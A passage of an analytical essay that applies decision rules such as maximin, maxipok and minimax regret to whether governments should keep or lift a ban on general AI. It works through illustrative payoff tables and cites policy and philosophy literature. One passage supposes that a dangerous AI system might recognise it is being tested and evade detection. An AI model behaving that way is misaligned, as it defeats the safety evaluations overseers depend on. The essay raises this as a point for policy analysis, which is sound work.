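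The philosopher Greg Bognar makes a related objection, that treating every state as equally likely and then maximising expected value gives the same answers as Gardiner's principle wherever the principle applies. The running case, with equal chances of danger and safety and a 5% miss rate, gives him some support. If safe general AI gained only 10 when the ban was lifted now and 8 after a test, testing would score about −23, and both expected value and maximin would keep the ban. The two rules disagreed earlier, when testing scored about 13 and narrowly beat the ban on expected value, but those numbers included a large benefit. Gardiner's defenders reply that assigning equal probabilities gives an illusion of control, because it treats an unfamiliar danger like a casino game.

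When precaution would mean giving up a lot, Sunstein asks how much worse the worst outcome is than the other bad ones, and how much people lose by avoiding it. In one of his examples, a new technology could bring in $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million a year at worst. Maximin would require a ban, but he thinks a regulator might reasonably allow the technology, since a $10 million loss may not matter much.

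In the running table, the ban avoids a loss of 1,000 and gives up a gain of 100, which seems to favour keeping it. But Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense when it doesn't require very large sacrifices, and he expects the sacrifice to be large in the case of AI. He concludes that no simple rule settles the hardest cases, although strong protective measures are reasonable when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. His approach also requires someone to estimate how much worse one outcome is than another, while maximin only requires ranking them.

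Economists who criticised Rawls argued that only a person with infinite risk aversion would choose maximin. Most people would accept a one-in-a-million chance of something terrible in return for near certainty of great wealth. Sunstein replies that this example states the odds, whereas the case for maximin assumes that the chooser doesn't know them. He concedes that the objection has some force when the chooser knows the range in which the odds fall. If the chance of catastrophe is between 0.02% and 0.05%, maximin still requires rejecting the risk however large the gain, just as it would if the range were 20% to 50%.

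Another possible reply is to accept the risk aversion but limit it. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends risk avoidance as a better basis for precaution than a dislike of unknown odds, and it includes versions that give worst cases extra weight without ignoring everything else. A simple way to apply this to the ban is to take the difference between the best and worst results of lifting it, 1,100, multiply that by the square of the chance that general AI is safe, and add the product to the worst result, −1,000. Squaring reduces the weight of the good outcome, so a 90% chance of safety counts as 81%. Under this formula, lifting the ban now beats keeping it if the chance of danger is below about 4.7%, compared with 9.1% under expected value. A government that used the formula would be unusually cautious, but good enough safety evidence could persuade it to lift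 the ban, though it would once again need a probability that general AI is safe.

Sunstein takes most seriously the objection that regulators are rarely in complete uncertainty, though he thinks exceptions occur. This limits how often they need maximin. Maximin also ignores what they do know about probabilities. A government following it would do exactly the same after learning that the chance of catastrophe was at most 1%. Sunstein imagines a society that faces ten or twenty possible catastrophes of unknown probability and as many lesser hazards, some with a 90% chance of happening. Under maximin, it should spend heavily on preventing each catastrophe, even if this leaves nothing for the hazards that are very likely.

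### Why stop at a safety law?

*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson 2024) uses maximin to argue for regulating AI. Tokson, a law professor, was replying to the computer scientists behind the publication AI Snake Oil, who think that estimates of extinction risk are too uncertain to justify restrictions. He points out that governments already act on climate change and pandemics without being able to calculate the risks precisely. He argues that when a new technology could cause a catastrophe, governments can choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome, which for AI means regulating now. He calls SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, "a small step in the right direction". The governor later vetoed the bill.

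Maximin gives no reason to prefer such a small step to doing nothing. A safety law might make catastrophe less likely, but extinction would still be possible, so the worst outcome would be just as bad with the law as without it. In the running table, testing first and lifting now also have the same worst result. If a ban is another option, and it holds, its worst outcome is better than that of either alternative, so maximin recommends it.

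A ban on superintelligence has serious support. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Polling by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that 64% of Americans think nobody should develop it until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Maximin is stricter than both positions, because it would keep the ban even after scientists had agreed, in case they were wrong.

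Tokson could reply that a ban would block too many benefits. He accepts that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers thought the lost benefits probably outweighed the harms. But maximin doesn't weigh benefits against harms, so this would be a reason to use another rule.

He also argues that experts can roughly estimate the chance of extinction by multiplying the probabilities of three steps: someone builds AI more capable than humans, its goals conflict with human interests, and humanity dies out as a result. For each step they can look at precedents, such as animals that invasive species have driven to extinction. If he is right, the government has some information about probabilities and less reason to use maximin. SB 1047 is easier to defend by arguing that it would have made a catastrophe less likely at a modest cost.

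### When the ban itself ends in catastrophe

So far the ban has scored zero in every state, but real precautions can fail. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, argue that Rawls's reasoning does not transfer to climate policy for this reason, among others. Rawls's choosers face two clearly defined options, one of which is acceptable even at its worst, whereas governments face options that nobody has fully worked out, and the precautions may bring catastrophic risks of their own. A strict climate policy might also push polluting industries abroad, or help to elect a government that abandons climate policy. A ban on general AI could have similar effects, such as driving developers to countries that don't enforce it.

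Suppose the list includes a state in which keeping the ban leads to catastrophe, while lifting it would have gone well. For example, a secret project might build a dangerous system without outside scrutiny, although companies working openly would have built a safe one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* notes that there are no good ways to verify compliance with AI agreements, so such a project is hard to rule out. Alternatively, an engineered virus might kill everyone when safe general AI would have produced a vaccine in time. In this state, keeping the ban scores −1,000 and lifting it now scores 100.

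If the only options are to lift the ban now or keep it, the two dangerous columns have the same values, so the table can combine them:

| Option | General AI is dangerous | General AI is safe | The ban ends in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift now | −1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Keep the ban | 0 | 0 | −1,000 |

Both options now have a worst result of −1,000, so maximin ranks them equally. One way to break the tie is to compare the next-worst results, which favours lifting the ban (100) over keeping it (0). Adding one column, however improbable its scenario, has changed the recommendation from keeping the ban permanently to lifting it today.

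The tie-break depends on how finely one divides the states, although maximin itself doesn't. If the two dangerous columns stay separate, lifting the ban scores −1,000 twice and keeping it scores −1,000 only once, so comparing the next-worst results favours the ban.

The tie also depends on scoring both catastrophes at exactly −1,000. Suppose instead that the ban fails by giving its enforcers the power to set up a permanent world dictatorship. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges some authoritarian risk from its own proposal, although it rates the risk on the current path as higher. Maximin keeps the ban if such a dictatorship scores −900, but lifts it if the dictatorship is worse than extinction and scores −1,100. This small difference in score decides the answer even if one catastrophe is a thousand times more likely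 than the other.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives an example in which trying to prevent harm can lead to the worst outcome. A lake is dying, and adding iron acetate might save it, but the chemical would harm animals that drink the water. If the lake would die anyway, adding the chemical scores −17 and doing nothing scores −12. Under maximin, people should therefore leave the lake alone, which Hansson calls the precautionary choice. A government can't assume that a ban is the cautious option just because it is restrictive.

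Dominitz and Manski warn that changing the list of states can greatly change the decision, even if the options, values and rule stay the same. They want a realistic list, short enough to reflect what people know but not so short that it depends on knowledge nobody has. They admit that "realistic" is a vague word.

Even a vague standard has to apply equally to both options. If a government takes extinction by general AI seriously because experts worry about it and can describe how it might happen, it should apply the same test to secret development. It could leave the failed ban off the list if it had good evidence that inspectors would find any secret project and that general AI would not be the only way to prevent some other coming disaster. Without such evidence, maximin doesn't clearly support keeping the ban for ever.

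### Maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome

Bostrom took this problem further in a 2013 article on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. No option can remove that risk entirely, so extinction is a possible outcome of every option. Maximin then favours whatever would be best if extinction were about to happen, which Bostrom said would mean we should all start partying as if there were no tomorrow.

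Nick Bostrom proposed another rule, maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He meant it as a rule of thumb for people trying to do good impartially. If p is the chance that general AI is dangerous and f is the chance that the ban ends in catastrophe, then under maxipok lifting the ban now is better than keeping it when p is smaller than f. If a test is available, the chance of catastrophe from testing first is p times the miss rate. With a p of 10% and a miss rate of 5%, that chance is 0.5%, so testing first is better than keeping the ban if f is above 0.5%.

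Maxipok therefore allows the ban to end, as long as keeping it is also dangerous. If f is zero, any chance of catastrophe from lifting the ban keeps it in place for ever. The size of the benefits makes no difference under maxipok either. A future in which medicine has ended ageing counts the same as one in which it hasn't, since both are OK.

MacAskill and Assadi criticise this indifference in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI. They imagine a 1% risk of extinction from bioweapons this century. A strong world government could remove the risk, but it would lock in authoritarian control and make all future civilisation 5% worse. Maxipok recommends the world government. But if extinction is worth 0 and survival without the government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with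 it.

Their formula compares an action x with a baseline b in which people do nothing useful:

Change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the value of the future if people avoid it. Maxipok counts the 0.01 × 100 = 1 that the world government gains from greater safety, but not the 5 it loses because the future is worse.

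This would not matter if nearly every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, an assumption MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. Its defenders might say that any decent society will eventually reach a near-best form, that value has a ceiling which most good futures would approach, or that the best use of resources is so much better than the rest that nothing else counts. MacAskill and Assadi find these arguments weak. An immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care. Different groups could divide up space and use their shares well or badly, which would produce futures of every quality in between.

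A defender of maxipok could still argue that the effects of everything except existential catastrophes fade with time. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, replies that general AI could make institutions permanent. A system enforcing a constitution could store copies of itself in many places and use them to check that its goals had not changed.

A permanent ban might have drawbacks of this kind. If enforcing it took worldwide surveillance that made the future 5% worse, the ban would be worth having only if it removed a risk of catastrophe above 5%. But MacAskill and Assadi also give a reason to keep a ban for some time, even if the risk of catastrophe is low. They expect the arrival of general AI to be one of the moments when values and power become locked in, and they suggest that international agreements could delay it while people think about what kind of future they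 want. They also recommend that major treaties include reauthorisation clauses, so that governments have to renew them explicitly.

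## Does minimax regret allow the ban to be lifted?

When Savage complained in 1951 that maximin was too pessimistic, he also described another way to choose without probabilities, which economists now call minimax regret. Regret here is a number, not a feeling. It is the gap, in a given state, between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded. The chooser works out the largest regret that each option could bring and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. *Structural models for policy-making* (2021) also credits the idea to a 1948 work by Niehans. In the notation used earlier for maximin, the rule is:

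min over options c of [ max over states s of ( max over options d of w(d, s) − w(c, s) ) ]

The two rules give different answers in the earlier example, where one option yields 7 or 6 and the other yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first option. Minimax regret selects the second because it is never more than 1 short of the best result available in each state, while the first option is 8 short in the first state.

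### Building the regret table

For the ban, the first step is to find the best option in each state. If general AI is dangerous, the best option is to keep the ban, which yields 0. If it is safe, the best option is to lift the ban now, which yields 100. The second step is to subtract each option's result in a state from the best result in that state.

Testing needs one more calculation. Suppose for now that the government knows the miss rate, m. If general AI is dangerous, testing yields −5 when the test catches the danger and −1,000 when it doesn't, which averages −(5 + 995m). The regrets are then:

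| Option | Regret if general AI is dangerous | Regret if general AI is safe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift now | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Test, then lift if the system passes | 5 + 995m | 20 | The larger of the two |
| Keep the ban | 0 | 100 | 100 |

If no test is available, the government keeps the ban, because the maximum regret is 100 for keeping it and 1,000 for lifting it. Unlike maximin, minimax regret depends on the size of the benefits. If safe general AI were worth 100 million instead of 100, the government would lift the ban at once.

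With only two options and two states, minimax regret always gives the same answer as treating the states as equally likely. Unlike that method, minimax regret doesn't change its answer if someone splits the safe state into ten states with identical payoffs.

With more options, minimax regret may select one that would not have the best expected value under any set of probabilities. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) gives an example with three options and three states. The regrets are 4, 3 and 3 for the first option, 0, 5 and 2 for the second, and 5, 0 and 0 for the third. Minimax regret selects the first.

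### How good does the test have to be?

Testing beats keeping the ban when its largest regret is below 100. The regret of 20 in the safe state is already below that, so the condition is:

5 + 995m < 100

This holds when the miss rate m is below 95/995, or about 9.5%. At a miss rate of 5%, the largest regret from testing is about 55. Reducing the miss rate below about 1.5% doesn't lower the largest regret any further, because it is then the 20 lost to delay and testing costs if general AI was safe all along.

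For a benefit B, a loss L and a test cost c, the general condition is:

Miss rate < (B − c) / (L − c)

This assumes that testing a safe system and then lifting the ban is still better than never lifting it. The threshold happens to be close to the break-even probability of 9.1%, but it applies to how often a dangerous system would pass the test, not to how likely general AI is to be dangerous. Governments that disagree about that likelihood would therefore get the same answer.

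They would still have to agree on the values. If the loss from a catastrophe is 100,000 instead of 1,000, the highest acceptable miss rate falls to about 0.1%. If narrow tools already supply nine-tenths of the benefits, so that B is 10, it falls to about 0.5%. Someone who thinks extinction is infinitely bad would keep the ban unless the test never missed.

The rule is also not neutral between optimists and pessimists, even though it uses no probabilities. Suppose the miss rate is 9%, just low enough for the rule to choose testing. A government that maximised expected value would choose testing only if it put the chance of danger between about 2% and 46%. Somebody who put it at 60% would calculate that testing has an expected value of about −25.

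Maximin rejected even a perfect test. Minimax regret favors such a test, because its largest regret is 20, far lower than that of the other options. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), a paper on training AI agents, proves more generally that if success and failure are clearly separated, and some plan succeeds wherever success is possible, minimax regret selects such a plan, while maximin may not.

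### What if nobody knows the miss rate?

The calculation so far averaged over the test's hits and misses. The original table instead treats "the test misses the danger" as a separate state. In that column, testing yields −1,000 and keeping the ban yields 0, so testing has a regret of 1,000. Testing and lifting now then have the same largest regret, and minimax regret again selects keeping the ban, whose largest regret is only 100.

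For the same test, regret depends on how a failure is treated. If it is treated as a miss rate, the regret formula multiplies the loss by that rate. If it is treated as a state, the full loss counts even if the test fails only once in a million times, because a state has no probability attached. Maximin keeps the ban under either treatment, so this choice doesn't explain the difference between maximin and minimax regret.

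The right treatment depends on the evidence. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) uses a statistical version of the rule, taken from Wald, in which the chooser judges a plan by its average result over all the data a test might produce. Each state then specifies how well the test performs. A government doesn't need to know the exact miss rate. If it has good evidence that the rate is at most 4%, the largest regret from testing is about 45, at a rate of 4%, and minimax regret leads it to choose testing. If it has no evidence about the rate, it has to include a state in which the test misses every dangerous system, and minimax regret leads it to keep the ban.

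So minimax regret can allow the ban to be lifted, but only if the government can establish an upper limit on the test's miss rate. That is hard if a dangerous system might recognise that it is being tested. A test that had caught every fault in simpler systems could miss most of the faults in such a system, and the test's past record would not reveal this.

Minimax regret can also lead the government to run a test and then ignore the result. Suppose the miss rate is 5%, the government chooses to test, and the system passes. If the government now applies minimax regret afresh to the choice between lifting and keeping the ban, it will keep the ban. A pass doesn't rule out danger, so the maximum regret from lifting the ban is still about 1,000, compared with 100 from keeping it.

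A government that maximised expected value would not get stuck in this way. If it started from a 10% chance of danger, it would lift the ban after one pass. Under minimax regret, lifting the ban after a pass is justified only as part of a plan made before the test. A government using the rule would therefore have to bind itself in advance, perhaps with a law that ends the ban automatically when a system passes. Critics could object, with some reason, that it was binding itself because it expected to want a different decision after the test.

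### Why do economists use it?

Minimax regret has become a standard rule in the theory of policy choice. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of that literature, says that minimax methods have been the most widely used since a 2004 paper by Manski, and that expected regret is the usual measure of loss. Planners also use the rule, often calling it "least worst regret". Anderson and Zachary report that Britain's National Grid used it in an annual review of which parts of the electricity network to reinforce.

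One attraction of minimax regret is that it comes with a guarantee. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) explains that, in automated decision making, no other plan can do better than the chosen one by more than the stated regret. With a 5% miss rate, a government that tests can tell the public that no other option on the list would have been better by more than about 55 on average, whichever state turns out to be true. Dominitz and Manski describe the same quantity as the option's greatest distance from the best possible choice.

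Minimax regret also gives little weight to disasters that the decision can't affect, so it avoids the problem that Bostrom found in maximin. If an asteroid would wipe out humanity with or without the ban, every option has a regret of about zero in that state, and the government can ignore it. Anderson and Zachary compared the two rules using random costs between 0 and 1, with two equally likely states and three options. Minimax regret did slightly better, with an average cost of 0.329 compared with 0.343 for maximin, but the test included no catastrophes.

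Manski objects that researchers in medical trials often keep the existing treatment unless the evidence for a new one passes a conventional statistical test. This treats the two possible mistakes unequally and ignores how much harm each would do. Regret is calculated the same way for both mistakes, by multiplying the chance of the mistake by the size of the loss. For the ban, this means that the acceptable miss rate depends on the size of the possible losses. A regulator who borrowed the 5% used in medicine would be too strict with the table's values and far too lenient if the loss from a catastrophe were 100,000.

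He also points out that a planner who can divide a population between two treatments will usually do so under minimax regret, to avoid putting all the eggs in one basket. For the ban without a test, the formula gives lifting a share of:

100 / (100 + 1,000) = 9.1%

The largest regret then falls from 100 to about 91. But no government can lift the ban for only one person in eleven, because an extinction would kill everyone. A government could instead hold a lottery with a one-in-eleven chance of lifting the ban. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that, under deep uncertainty, the rule always randomises between two options if randomising is allowed. Few people would want to settle the future of humanity by lottery, and if the draw favoured lifting the ban, a government that applied the rule again would overturn the result.

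The usual interpretation of regret also works poorly for extinction. *Producing Policy Recommendations* suggests interpreting the largest regret as the most compensation that a policymaker might have to pay. Nobody would be left to compensate after an extinction, whereas a government that kept the ban could compensate people for lost income, though not patients who died waiting for a cure.

Another argument for minimax regret is that it gives people a reason to gather information. Savage objected to maximin partly because someone using it might ignore even extensive evidence. Parmigiani replied in 1992 that minimax regret has the same flaw, since its users would never pay for some relevant experiments. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, thinks this reply proves less than it seems to. In some cases no experiment has any value under maximin, but he can always devise one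 worth paying for under minimax regret. Even people who maximise expected value sometimes refuse to pay for relevant experiments.

The running case supports his view. The government would pay nothing for a test under maximin, but up to 85 for a perfect one under minimax regret. At that price, the payment plus the 15 lost to delay if general AI is safe would equal 100, the regret from keeping the ban.

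### One more state can reverse the answer

All this assumes that the ban works. Suppose that the list also includes the earlier state in which keeping the ban ends in catastrophe and lifting it would have gone well. If the only options are to lift now or keep the ban, the regrets are:

| Option | General AI is dangerous | General AI is safe | The ban ends in catastrophe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
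| Lift now | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Keep the ban | 0 | 100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |

Under minimax regret, the government now lifts the ban at once. The options tied under maximin on these values, and minimax regret breaks the tie, but not for a good reason. Keeping the ban has a maximum regret of 1,100 because people could suffer the catastrophe and also miss the benefits, and the 100 for the missed benefits decides the matter. As with maximin, the probability of the new state makes no difference. If the failed ban scored −899 instead of −1,000, its regret would be 999, and the government would keep the ban.

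The result is stranger when testing is also an option. If the government could finish testing before the ban failed, testing would yield 80 in the new state, a regret of 20. Testing would then have the smallest maximum regret at any miss rate below 100%. Minimax regret previously required a miss rate below 9.5%, but it would now favor testing even if the test missed 99 out of 100 dangerous systems, because lifting the ban now and keeping it both have such large maximum regrets.

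Anderson and Zachary show that this sensitivity is inherent in minimax rules. If a planner has to choose one quantity, such as how much generating capacity to buy, and costs vary smoothly, at most two scenarios determine the answer, however many the planner lists. With n quantities, at most n + 1 scenarios matter. In their view, planners who use such rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities often end up relying on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. For the ban, people would argue about whether to include a particular scenario involving secret laboratories instead of how likely a catastrophe is.

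### Options that nobody chooses

The list of options also matters, and it creates a problem for minimax regret that maximin and expected value do not have. Suppose a government can either keep the ban or issue a limited licence that lets one closely watched company build general AI. The licence yields −60 if general AI is dangerous and 100 if it is safe.

| Option | Dangerous | Safe | Largest regret |
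|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the ban | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Limited licence | −60 | 100 | 60 |

The licence has the lower maximum regret. An adviser then suggests a third option, keeping the ban and also closing the factories that make advanced chips. This is worth 50 if general AI is dangerous, since it stops secret projects, and −80 if it is safe, since people lose many useful products for nothing.

| Option | Dangerous | Safe | Largest regret |
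|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the ban | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Limited licence | −60 | 100 | 110 |
| Ban and close factories | 50 | −80 | 180 |

The government now keeps the ban. It doesn't close the factories, and the ban and the licence yield what they did before. But if general AI is dangerous, the best available result is now 50 instead of 0, so the licence falls 110 short of it.

Someone defending the rule could say that regret is supposed to measure this. Before the adviser spoke, the worst mistake the government could make with a licence was to lose 60. Now it could also have missed a chance to gain 50, and a larger possible mistake is a reason to be careful. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats such reversals as a sign of deep uncertainty. Someone who assigned a probability to every state and maximised expected value would never change her mind because of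 an option she rejects.

The objection is that the government has learned nothing about general AI. An unchosen option can sometimes carry information. For example, if a town offers free bottled water, residents may wonder whether the tap water is safe. *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?*, an online discussion, considers whether such cases explain away the whole problem. One participant could not think of any rational-seeming preferences that depend on unchosen options once people have already considered every option on offer. In the table above, an unchosen option can't reveal anything new, because the table already states what every option yields in every state.

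Stoye's interpretation also does more to explain why people without probabilities might choose this way than to justify the choice. A government would still have to tell the company why it lost its licence over a factory closure that nobody intends to carry out.

The dependence also lets people with a stake in the result manipulate it. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the single best one in some state, adding another option with suitable values can make it win. In the running case, a company that wants the ban lifted now could propose a crash programme worth 1,100 if general AI is safe and −1,100 if it is dangerous. With a 5% miss rate, the largest regrets become 1,100 for keeping the ban, 1,020 for testing, 1,000 for lifting now and 1,100 for the crash programme. Lifting now has the smallest of these, so the government rejects the programme and lifts the ban.

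One remedy is to compare each option with the median option in each state rather than the best. Anderson and Zachary find that this makes the manipulation they describe harder, since one extravagant proposal hardly moves a median. A government could also fix the list of options before anyone calculates regrets and leave out proposals it would never carry out, though somebody would still have to decide which proposals those were.

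Even without manipulation, minimax regret can produce a cycle. Anderson and Zachary describe three options, x, y and z. When only two are available, the rule selects y over x, z over y, and x over z. If a parliament used the rule to vote on two options at a time, the winner would depend on the order of the votes.

In another of their examples, a planner considers two identical projects whose losses add up. Going ahead with a project causes a loss of 3 in one state, and skipping it causes a loss of 4 in the other. Under minimax regret, the planner should approve both projects when judging them separately but only one when judging them together. The same could happen if a government issued exemptions from the ban. Two officials who each judged one application would approve both, while one official who judged them together would approve only one.

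### Which principle to give up?

Stoye approaches the rule through axioms, which are basic conditions that a reasonable way of choosing might have to meet. Anderson and Zachary summarise one of his results as showing that only minimax regret satisfies a particular set of eight axioms. Two of them keep a weaker form of the independence that minimax regret violates in the licence example. Under the first, if nothing is uncertain because each option yields the same result in every state, adding an option can't change the choice unless the chooser picks the new option. Under the second, the same holds if, in every state, some existing option is at least as good as the new one.

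These axioms block the crudest kinds of manipulation. Adding "keep the ban and burn some money" to the list doesn't change the regret of any other option, because keeping the ban is better in every state. People don't always meet even this weak condition. *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2018) describes an experiment in which 36% of 106 people chose a good pen over $6 in cash. When the experimenters offered another 115 people an ugly pen as well, only 2% chose the ugly pen, but 46% chose the good one.

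Anderson and Zachary prove that if a rule based on regrets satisfies full independence and some mild technical conditions, it is equivalent to expected value with some set of probabilities. A government therefore has to accept either that rejected options can affect its choice or that it is acting on probabilities, even if it never states them. Savage, whose 1954 axioms lead to expected value, suggested minimax regret without endorsing it, according to *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*.

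Puppe and Schlag (2006) found that an older set of axioms, by the mathematician John Milnor, singles out maximin only if the payoffs possible in different states overlap. If some states are always worse than all the others, a chooser can ignore them without breaking the axioms. Puppe and Schlag found that the result for minimax regret depends on overlap in a similar way. In the running table, the payoffs run from −1,000 to 0 when general AI is dangerous and from 0 to 100 when it is safe, so they meet only at zero. Milnor's axioms therefore give weak support for using either rule when one state is so much worse than another.

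Manski doesn't claim that any axiom or argument makes the rule the right one. He thinks that when no option is at least as good as the others in every state, a government can call its choice reasonable but not optimal. He leaves society to decide how much each outcome matters and researchers to list the states that the evidence doesn't rule out. For the ban, the public or its representatives would have to decide whether a catastrophe counts as −1,000 or −100,000, and scientists would have to say whether a miss rate of 20% is still possible.

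### Has anyone applied it to AI policy?

Nobody appears to have published an analysis that uses minimax regret to decide whether to ban general AI or lift such a ban. The closest work is on related questions. Dominitz and Manski set out the rule in their paper on superintelligence, but they use decision theory to ask whether AI will handle missing data better than people do. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies minimax regret to training AI agents, to make them less likely to pursue the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations.

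Writers on regulation have paid more attention to other rules. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* mentions AI as a possible case for maximin. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, lists runaway AI among the catastrophes whose probability American agencies may be unable to estimate. He discusses a formula that takes a weighted average of an option's best and worst cases, and he attributes its appeal partly to regret, since people regret missed opportunities as well as disasters. But the formula scores each option separately, whereas minimax regret compares every option with the best one in each state of the world.

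The reason for the gap may be partly practical. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) notes that researchers have worked out exact minimax-regret rules for very few problems that involve data, so policymakers often can't use them. The table here avoids that difficulty because it has only three options and a test with one number.

Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio applied minimax regret to climate policy in 2021. They treated each of several credible climate models as possibly correct, and used an economic model to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. Climate scientists had dozens of climate models, which they could compare with past temperatures. A government deciding about general AI would have to start with scenarios that nobody has been able to check against past observations.

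## What if experts can agree on a range of probabilities?

A government may know which scenarios are possible and roughly how likely they are, without having a single probability for each. Suppose an expert panel can't agree on how likely general AI is to be dangerous, but all its members accept that the chance is between 1% and 15%. These bounds are illustrative, like the values in the running table. Suppose also that no test is available, so the government has to choose between lifting the ban now and keeping it.

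Lifting the ban has an expected value of 100 − 1,100p, which is 89 if p is 1% and −65 if p is 15%. Keeping the ban is worth 0 at every p. If the whole range lay below the break-even probability of 9.1%, lifting would be better whatever the true probability was. But the range includes 9.1%, so the government needs another rule to decide.

*Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002) interprets such bounds as prices. Someone who puts the chance of an event between 1% and 15% would pay less than 1 cent for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and would want more than 15 cents to sell one. At prices in between, she would neither buy nor sell. Someone with a single probability of 8% would buy at any price below 8 cents and sell at any price above it. Nobody could collect on a ticket that pays out after human extinction, so for the ban, the experts would have to state their bounds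 directly.

### Judging each option by its least favourable probability

The best-known rule for a probability range is maxmin expected utility, from the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. A government using it works out the expected value of each option at every probability in the range, and then judges the option by the lowest of these values:

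max over options c of [ min over p in the range of the expected value of c at p ]

Lifting the ban does worst when p is 15%, so it scores −65. Keeping the ban scores 0, so the government keeps it. The formula's threshold for lifting the ban is an upper bound on p of 9.1%, below which lifting scores above 0.

Maximin had no such threshold, because its worst case stayed at −1,000 however strong the evidence of safety was. Maxmin expected utility also depends on how good general AI might be. If safe general AI were worth 200 instead of 100, lifting the ban would score 20 at a 15% probability of the worst case, and the government would lift it.

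The lower bound makes no difference to the choice. A government facing a range of 1% to 15% makes the same choice as one facing 14% to 15%, although the second has much more reason to worry. The ban would stay even if experts found evidence that the danger might be as low as one in a million, as long as they could not rule out 15%.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on a person's choices, as Savage had done for expected value. In the standard theory, someone who prefers option A to option B should still prefer A if a coin toss might replace either option with a third option C. Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened this condition, requiring it only when C gives the same result in every state. They also assumed uncertainty aversion, meaning that a person who finds two options equally good never finds a mixture of them worse.

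*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, a later paper by Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), explains the change with a simple case. One bet pays 1 in the first of two states and nothing in the second, and another bet does the reverse. Somebody who knows nothing about the odds might call the bets equally good. But she could reasonably prefer half of each bet to either bet alone, because the mix pays ½ for certain. Mixing a bet with itself wouldn't remove the uncertainty in this way.

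Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone who meets their conditions chooses as if she had a set of probabilities and judged each option by whichever was least favourable to it. The theorem describes her choices and doesn't require the set to come from evidence, so it can't show that a government should use the bounds its experts give.

### Giving some weight to the favourable end

Judging an option only by its worst probability seems extreme to many people. A natural compromise is to take a weighted average of the worst and best expected values in the range. The idea goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who proposed such an average for plain outcomes. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) gives the version for probability ranges, which comes from a 2004 paper by Ghirardato and colleagues. In it, α is the weight on the worst case:

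Score = α × (lowest expected value) + (1 − α) × (highest expected value)

For lifting the ban, this is:

−65α + 89(1 − α) = 89 − 154α

Lifting the ban scores above zero if α is below 89/154, or about 58%. A government that gives equal weight to both ends of the range scores lifting at 12, so it lifts the ban. If it instead gives the worst case three-quarters of the weight, lifting scores −26.5 and the government keeps the ban.

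The range matters a lot here, because knowing that the chance of danger is at most 15% makes the worst case much less bad. If the government instead applied the same average to the raw outcomes, −1,000 and 100, it would lift the ban only if it gave the worst case less than 9.1% of the weight.

With only these two options, the mixture gives the same answer as expected value at a probability that lies a fraction α of the way up the range. An α of 50% is equivalent to a p of 8%, and an α of 75% to a p of 11.5%. A critic can therefore object that the government has chosen a probability and called it an attitude. But α can stay the same from one decision to the next while the range changes with the subject. A government could adopt one α for dangerous technologies in general, before it knew which answer that would give for AI. However, the evidence about AI doesn't determine whether α should be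 50% or 60%, and in this case that choice decides whether the ban stays.

### Why minimax regret comes down to the midpoint

When the government applied minimax regret directly to outcomes, it kept the ban, because the largest regret was 1,000 for lifting it and 100 for keeping it. With a range of probabilities, the states become the possible values of p, and the regret at each value is the gap in expected value between the chosen option and the better one.

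At 15%, lifting the ban is worth −65 and keeping it is worth 0, so lifting has a regret of 65. At 1%, lifting is worth 89, so keeping the ban has a regret of 89. These are each option's largest possible regrets. Lifting has the smaller one, so under minimax regret the government lifts the ban.

The expected value of lifting falls by the same amount, 11, for every percentage point added to p. The regret from choosing wrongly is therefore proportional to the distance between p and the break-even probability. If L is the lower bound and U the upper bound, the largest regrets are:

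Lifting: 1,100 × (U − 1/11)

Keeping: 1,100 × (1/11 − L)

Lifting has the smaller of the two when U − 1/11 is less than 1/11 − L. Adding L and 1/11 to both sides and dividing by two gives:

(L + U) / 2 < 1/11

The government therefore lifts the ban if the midpoint of the range is below 9.1%. The midpoint of 1% and 15% is 8%, so it lifts the ban. If the lower bound stayed at 1%, the upper bound could rise to about 17.2% before the decision changed.

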